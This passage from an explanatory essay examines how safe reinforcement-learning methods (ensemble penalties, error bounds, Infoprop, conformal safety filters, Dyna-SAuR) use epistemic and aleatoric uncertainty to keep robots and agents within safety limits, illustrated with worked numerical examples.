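$$n \times (\text{variance within members}) + n^2 \times (\text{variance between members})$$

Over $n$ uses, the variance in total harm from independent accidents grows in proportion to $n$, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The variance from a mistaken belief grows with $n^2$, because the mistake shifts the risk of every use in the same direction. Over 100 uses, A causes about 10 harms, with a standard deviation of 3. B also causes 10 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 20, because it has a four in five chance of causing none and a one in five chance of causing about 50.

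This is the best reason for an agent to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

Whether A is the safer choice depends on the kind of harm. Penalising spread makes sense when harms add up and a very large total is disproportionately bad. For example, a delivery firm that can cope with ten dented vans but not fifty should prefer A. If a single accident would be a disaster, B is much better, because A is almost certain to cause at least one accident over 100 uses and B has only a 20% chance of doing so. The penalty then favours the worse action. It also does so if the agent would give up an action after the first harm, since A would then cause almost exactly one harm on average and B only 0.2.

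Depeweg and colleagues' risk-sensitive criterion weights each part of the variance separately. The rule used here is the case where all the weight is on the variance between members. With equal weights, the penalty is the total standard deviation, which is 0.3 for both A and B, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose the true chance of harm from C is 40%. All five members make the same mistake, so the spread is zero and the penalty doesn't limit how often the agent uses C, which causes about 40 harms in 100 uses. If even the best parameters predict this badly, the error is what *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls *model inadequacy*, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman would count it as epistemic. A penalty based on ensemble spread misses this error however heavily it is weighted, because the spread is zero.

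### What the safety guarantees assume

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove how large the penalty has to be for an agent to stay within its cost limit. Their agent starts with a cautious *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that already meets the limit. This policy might come from a simulator or old records. While the agent tries out a new policy, it adds the cost so far to the penalised cost it predicts if it switches to the cautious one. When the sum reaches the limit, it switches for the rest of the run. According to their theorem, with high probability, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every run.

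The main assumption is a bound on the model's error. If $f(s,a)$ is the true average result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the model's prediction, then for all states and actions

$$|f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\, \sigma(s,a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty estimate and $\beta$ is a known multiplier. The theorem also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree, and that the cautious policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the outset.

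Under these assumptions, the weight on $\sigma$ is

$$\lambda = C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta}{s}$$

Here $C$ is usually the largest possible cost of a step, $d$ is the number of variables that describe the state, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much the next step's cost counts relative to this one's. $s$ is in the denominator because a small error in the predicted position of a car matters less if random jolts would make its position uncertain anyway.

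The resulting penalty can be very large. With $C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four variables, $\beta = 2$ and $s = 0.1$, the weight is 5,940. A spread of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions as $\sigma$. They report that it was reliable in practice, but training an ensemble doesn't guarantee that its spread satisfies the bound. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, larger weights kept the agent within its limit more consistently but earned less reward. The method stayed within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, and on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres. On the car, it ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

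These are good results for the whole system, but they are weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimate is accurate, because a sufficiently cautious fallback policy could keep the agent safe even if the estimate were poor. Wendl and colleagues found that the agent stayed safe under noise that breaks the theorem's Gaussian assumption, which they attribute to how conservative the fallback policy was.

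#### A bound on error without a correct split

The theorem requires only a number at least as large as the model's error, so no one has to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty to apply it. Wendl and colleagues mention that one way to get such a number without an ensemble is to bound the gap between a simulator and reality. If an engineer knows that a simulator never misplaces a car by more than 5 centimetres in one step, 5 centimetres can replace $\beta\sigma$ everywhere.

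A correct split doesn't supply the bound either. If B's five members are equally likely hypotheses, its epistemic standard deviation of 0.2 is correct. But if the pessimistic member is right, the average forecast of 0.1 is off by 0.4, which is twice the standard deviation. A bound with $\beta = 1$ therefore fails one time in five. Rare dangers need much larger multipliers. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that an action always causes harm, and otherwise it never does. The correct epistemic standard deviation is 0.032, but if the action does cause harm, the average forecast is off by 0.999, about 32 times as much.

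The agent's search makes the problem worse. Suppose it can choose among a thousand actions, each with a true cost of 0.4. The model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the uncertainty estimate is correctly 0.1 for every action. The lowest prediction will typically be about 0.08. A penalty with a weight of 1 raises it to 0.18, which is below the permitted 0.2, so the agent chooses an action whose true cost is twice the limit. A weight of 2 would usually prevent this. The more actions the agent can compare, the larger the weight has to be, even when every uncertainty estimate is right.

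Frauenknecht and colleagues start from a different error bound, which limits how far an agent's actual reward can fall short of the predicted reward. The bound depends on the largest mismatch between the true and learned dynamics in the region where the agent uses its model, and it grows with the length of the plan. If the mismatch is the same at every step and the agent values later rewards as much as early ones, the bound for a 100-step plan is about 92 times the bound for a 10-step plan.

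Since nobody can measure the mismatch directly, they use epistemic uncertainty as a stand-in, "assuming sufficient model capacity". That assumption excludes action C.

### What the penalised number is

Methods that penalise uncertainty measure it in quite different ways. One of the best known is MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Seo and colleagues describe MOPO's penalty as the largest noise level that any model in its ensemble predicts, which is nominally an aleatoric quantity.

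This can still penalise ignorance, because one member may predict a lot of noise where the others predict little. The largest variance that any member predicts is 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, so B would get the larger penalty, as it does when the penalty is the spread. But the agent would also be penalised for noise that all the members agree on, such as harmless gusts of wind on a familiar road.

Seo and colleagues use a relative of mutual information called the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*. It has the same form as mutual information, but uses a different definition of entropy that is easier to calculate for mixtures of bell curves. If two members predict the same noise, with standard deviation $s$, and their means are a distance $\delta$ apart, it equals

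$$\ln 2 - \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\delta^2/4s^2}\big)$$

For means that are 1 apart, this is 0.693 when $s$ is 0.1, 0.117 when $s$ is 1, and 0.001 when $s$ is 10. The variance between the members is 0.25 in all three cases.

Seo and colleagues compare their measure with the variance of the members' mean predictions. They call this variance total uncertainty and criticise it for mixing noise with ignorance. But the variance decomposition labels the same quantity epistemic, and Wendl and colleagues use its square root as their epistemic estimate. Seo and colleagues' measure and the variance differ in whether a given disagreement counts for less where outcomes are noisy. Wendl and colleagues' formula for the weight divides by the noise, which suggests that disagreement should count for less there.

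#### Disagreement as interference

When an agent simulates a long plan with an ensemble of models, the standard method picks a member at random for each step. This adds the members' disagreement to the noise, so simulated runs spread out more than real ones. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called *Infoprop* that tries to remove the extra spread. It combines the members' predictions into one and treats their disagreement as interference on a communication channel. Its uncertainty estimate is how much would remain unknown about the real next state once the agent has seen the simulated one.

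For a single variable, the formulas give a remaining variance of

$$\frac{\text{noise} \times \text{spread}}{\text{noise} + \text{spread}}$$

where noise and spread are both variances. The uncertainty estimate is the entropy of a bell curve with this variance. Noise and spread have the same role in the formula. If the noise is 4 and the spread is 0.04, the remaining variance is 0.04. If the noise is 0.04 and the spread is 4, it is also 0.04, although the members now disagree far more.

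This is justified only if the members' combined prediction is right. Where there is no noise, combining the predictions would then give the true next state, so wide disagreement would do no harm. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the combined prediction is right and that the model doesn't underestimate noise, but only in the region where the uncertainty estimate is low. On a simulated random walk, Infoprop's imagined runs stayed close to the real ones, while the standard method's spread too widely.

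Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe a small unicycle robot that learned to race using Infoprop. After 11 minutes of real driving, it substantially outperformed a controller that plans with equations of motion. This is good evidence that agents benefit from using a model only where it seems reliable. That benefit doesn't require the uncertainty estimate to measure only ignorance.

#### Taking the worst plausible value

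Some methods have no explicit penalty but make the agent plan with the most pessimistic of several estimates of an action's value, meaning the total future reward it leads to. SAC-N, a method from 2021, uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble for each action.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that taking the lowest value for each action separately ignores how the estimates are linked. Suppose one ensemble member's estimates are 10 for a northern route and 0 for a southern route, and another's are the reverse. An agent that chooses between the routes with equal probability can expect 5 whichever member is right. Taking the lowest value for each route separately gives 0 for both, which matches neither member's estimates. Their method, ERSAC, instead takes the worst case over a set of value combinations. This can be the smallest set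 that contains every member's estimates and all their weighted averages, and the random choice then keeps its value of 5. If the set is a box that covers each action's range separately, ERSAC reduces to SAC-N.

The worst case protects the agent only if the true values are in the set, so this approach also depends on a bound on error. The set can also shrink to a single point without the agent having learned anything, and the agent would then stop being cautious. Chenreddy and Delage note that their training loss can narrow the distribution of values to a point in this way without extra regularisation, and Bengs and colleagues found the same collapse in evidential networks.

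One example of where caution matters is a factory that decides when to replace a machine that is wearing out. A risk-averse manager always replaces it early, so the records contain almost nothing about old machines. An agent trained on those records can't learn how often old machines fail, and more records from the same manager wouldn't help.

### Counting uncertain places as failures

Instead of adding a penalty, a designer can forbid the agent from entering states where the estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Seo and colleagues do this with a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces any that would make a failure unavoidable. Their filter counts high uncertainty as a failure, alongside known hazards such as a falling block.

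*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using the uncertainty estimates on data held back from training. Suppose there are 99 held-back runs, each with one uncertainty score, and the designer accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. The threshold is then the 95th smallest score. If a new run comes from the same source as the held-back runs, its score will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time.

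This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs. It doesn't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger or ensure that the model is accurate on familiar inputs. Seo and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that predictions can be biased even for inputs similar to the training data.

The filter was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions.

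| Method | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Filter for known hazards only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Filter with generally cautious training (COMBO) | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| Also avoids high predicted noise | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| Also avoids unfamiliar inputs | 24% | 10% | 66% |
| Also avoids variance between members | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| Also avoids Jensen–Rényi divergence | 20% | 8% | 72% |

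Variance between members produced the fewest failures, but a difference of two percentage points in 1,000 attempts could easily be chance. Using variance also left 28% of the tasks unfinished. Among attempts that ended in success or failure, 25% failed with variance between members and 22% with the divergence. The divergence looks like the better choice for this task, but both measures capture disagreement, so the comparison doesn't show that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty works better than an estimate of total uncertainty.

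The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of uncertainty measure. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the divergence and the variance distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with average accuracies of 94% and 93% respectively. But raising the threshold for the divergence by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

#### A region that grows with data

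*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, in which the agent learns the safety filter itself. The filter trains entirely inside the learned model, where falling over does no damage. It earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and within the region where Infoprop's estimate is low, and loses 100 points for leaving that region or causing a failure. Entering an unfamiliar state therefore carries the same penalty as a failure. The agent then acts in the real environment under the filter, adds the results to its data and retrains the model, which usually enlarges the region.

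Eisele and colleagues tested their agent on a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a goal and on a simulated two-legged walker. The agent had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of the ten training runs. But it earned less reward on both tasks than an agent that used Infoprop without the filter.

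These counts exclude the initial data collection, which the researchers ran without safety constraints. The method needs this data because it starts from a model that is already accurate in some situations. Getting that model took 30,000 steps of data for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The method does not solve the problem of collecting this initial data safely.

Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that the method has no rigorous guarantee. Safety in the model carries over to reality only if the model is accurate throughout the permitted region.

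### What else the penalty can discourage

An agent may be penalised for something other than ignorance that matters to its task. Measures of how unusual an input is, like those in the robot-arm test, make the agent avoid inputs far from its data. That is often sensible, but a model with the right structure can be accurate far from its data. Eisele and colleagues found that their cart model was accurate in a considerably larger region than the one the agent was allowed to use, so the agent was avoiding some places that its model predicted well.

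The penalty can also reflect the designer's choice of starting weights. In Young's linear models, tripling the scale of the starting weights triples the spread. An action with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.2. Tripling the scale raises its spread to 0.15, so the agent has to avoid it, although the world and the data are the same. Flaws that shrink the spread instead let the agent do things it should avoid.

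An agent penalised for epistemic uncertainty may also avoid noisy outcomes, as with MOPO's penalty. Sometimes an agent should avoid noise, but for a different reason and by a different test. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses two separate checks when a robot wants to change the settings of its safety controller. The robot first rejects any setting on which the ensemble disagrees too much. It then checks the remaining settings by the average of the worst outcomes that the ensemble members predict.

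The second check can detect a risk even when all the members agree. Suppose a car needs to stop before a wall 36 metres away, and every member predicts an average braking distance of 30 metres. If they all predict a standard deviation of 2 metres, the worst 5% of stops average about 34 metres. If they all predict a standard deviation of 6 metres, the worst 5% average about 42 metres, so the car should slow down. According to Kim and colleagues, the check on disagreement limits how often the robot rejects familiar situations, and the check on noise limits risk only if the model's predictions are right.

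#### Avoiding what the agent could learn

The penalty can also prevent the exploration that would make it unnecessary. The rule forbids action B, but if the agent tried B twice without harm, the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis would fall from 20% to about 6%. The predicted cost would then be 0.03 and the spread 0.12, and their sum of 0.15 would be within the limit. Because the agent never tries B, it can't reduce its own uncertainty, even though there is an 80% chance that B is harmless. Someone else has to supply the data, perhaps from a supervised trial.

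Many methods do the opposite and direct agents towards epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic uncertainty to choose which past experiences an agent should study again, because the agent has most left to learn from the uncertain ones. Osband and colleagues' randomised ensembles likewise sent agents towards places where the ensemble members disagreed.

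Wendl and colleagues combine the two policies. Their agent receives a penalty for $\sigma$ when it predicts the cost of falling back on the cautious policy, and a bonus for $\sigma$ when it plans what to explore. It therefore seeks unfamiliar states from which it expects to be able to retreat. The method works only when retreat is possible, and some actions, such as giving a patient an irreversible treatment, leave no later chance to switch to the cautious policy.

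Dyna-SAuR's permitted region can grow only as the agent collects data inside it. The region grew enough for the cart to reach a goal far from the initial data. The walker, which has 17 state variables, performed strongly but stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider the region's slow growth a limitation of their method.

### Whether a crude penalty is good enough

A designer can reply that a penalty doesn't have to measure ignorance to prevent accidents. The robot-arm test supports this. The failure rate was 30% with a filter for known hazards, and all four ways of avoiding uncertainty, including the one based on noise, reduced it to between 18% and 25%.

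But a fall in failures may come from general caution, since a robot that never moves never topples a block. The results for COMBO, which makes an agent pessimistic without estimating its uncertainty, suggest that caution alone wasn't enough here. Its filter overrode 55% of the robot's actions, compared with 38% for the filter based on the divergence, yet the robot had twice as many failures with it. A more direct test would shuffle the uncertainty estimates among the situations the agent meets, which keeps the average penalty the same. If failures fall just as much with the shuffled estimates, the agent is benefiting from caution and not from knowing where to apply it.

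A designer who has a simulator can compare the uncertainty estimate with the model's real error. Eisele and colleagues did this for the first five models in one training run on the cart task. On each of two slices of the state space, they took a grid of 81 by 81 states, tried 32 actions in every state, and measured how far the predicted next state was from the true one. Every state-action pair that the method classed as certain had an error below 0.01. The guarantees require this kind of evidence, because it concerns error directly. However, the test covers only two slices of a simple task, and a real robot can't be placed in thousands of chosen states.

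Outside a simulator, the actions the agent is allowed to take are the most important to check, since action C is among them. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the squared distance between the ensemble's average and its training target to the disagreement, so that an error the members share can count as epistemic uncertainty. If the agent has used C often enough to see harm 40% of the time, the squared gap between 0.40 and the predicted 0.02 adds 0.144 to a disagreement of zero. The added term reveals the mistake, but only after the agent has caused some harm. Their targets also include the agent's own predictions of later rewards, so a mistake in those predictions can affect both the average and the target and go unnoticed.

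A designer can also count harms during supervised trials. If the agent takes permitted actions 300 times without causing harm, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 1%, provided the trials are independent. But errors due to ignorance tend to repeat. Three hundred passes through one junction may all depend on the same correct belief about that junction, and be weak evidence about the next one. So the trials should cover many junctions, in different weather and traffic, even if that means fewer passes through each.
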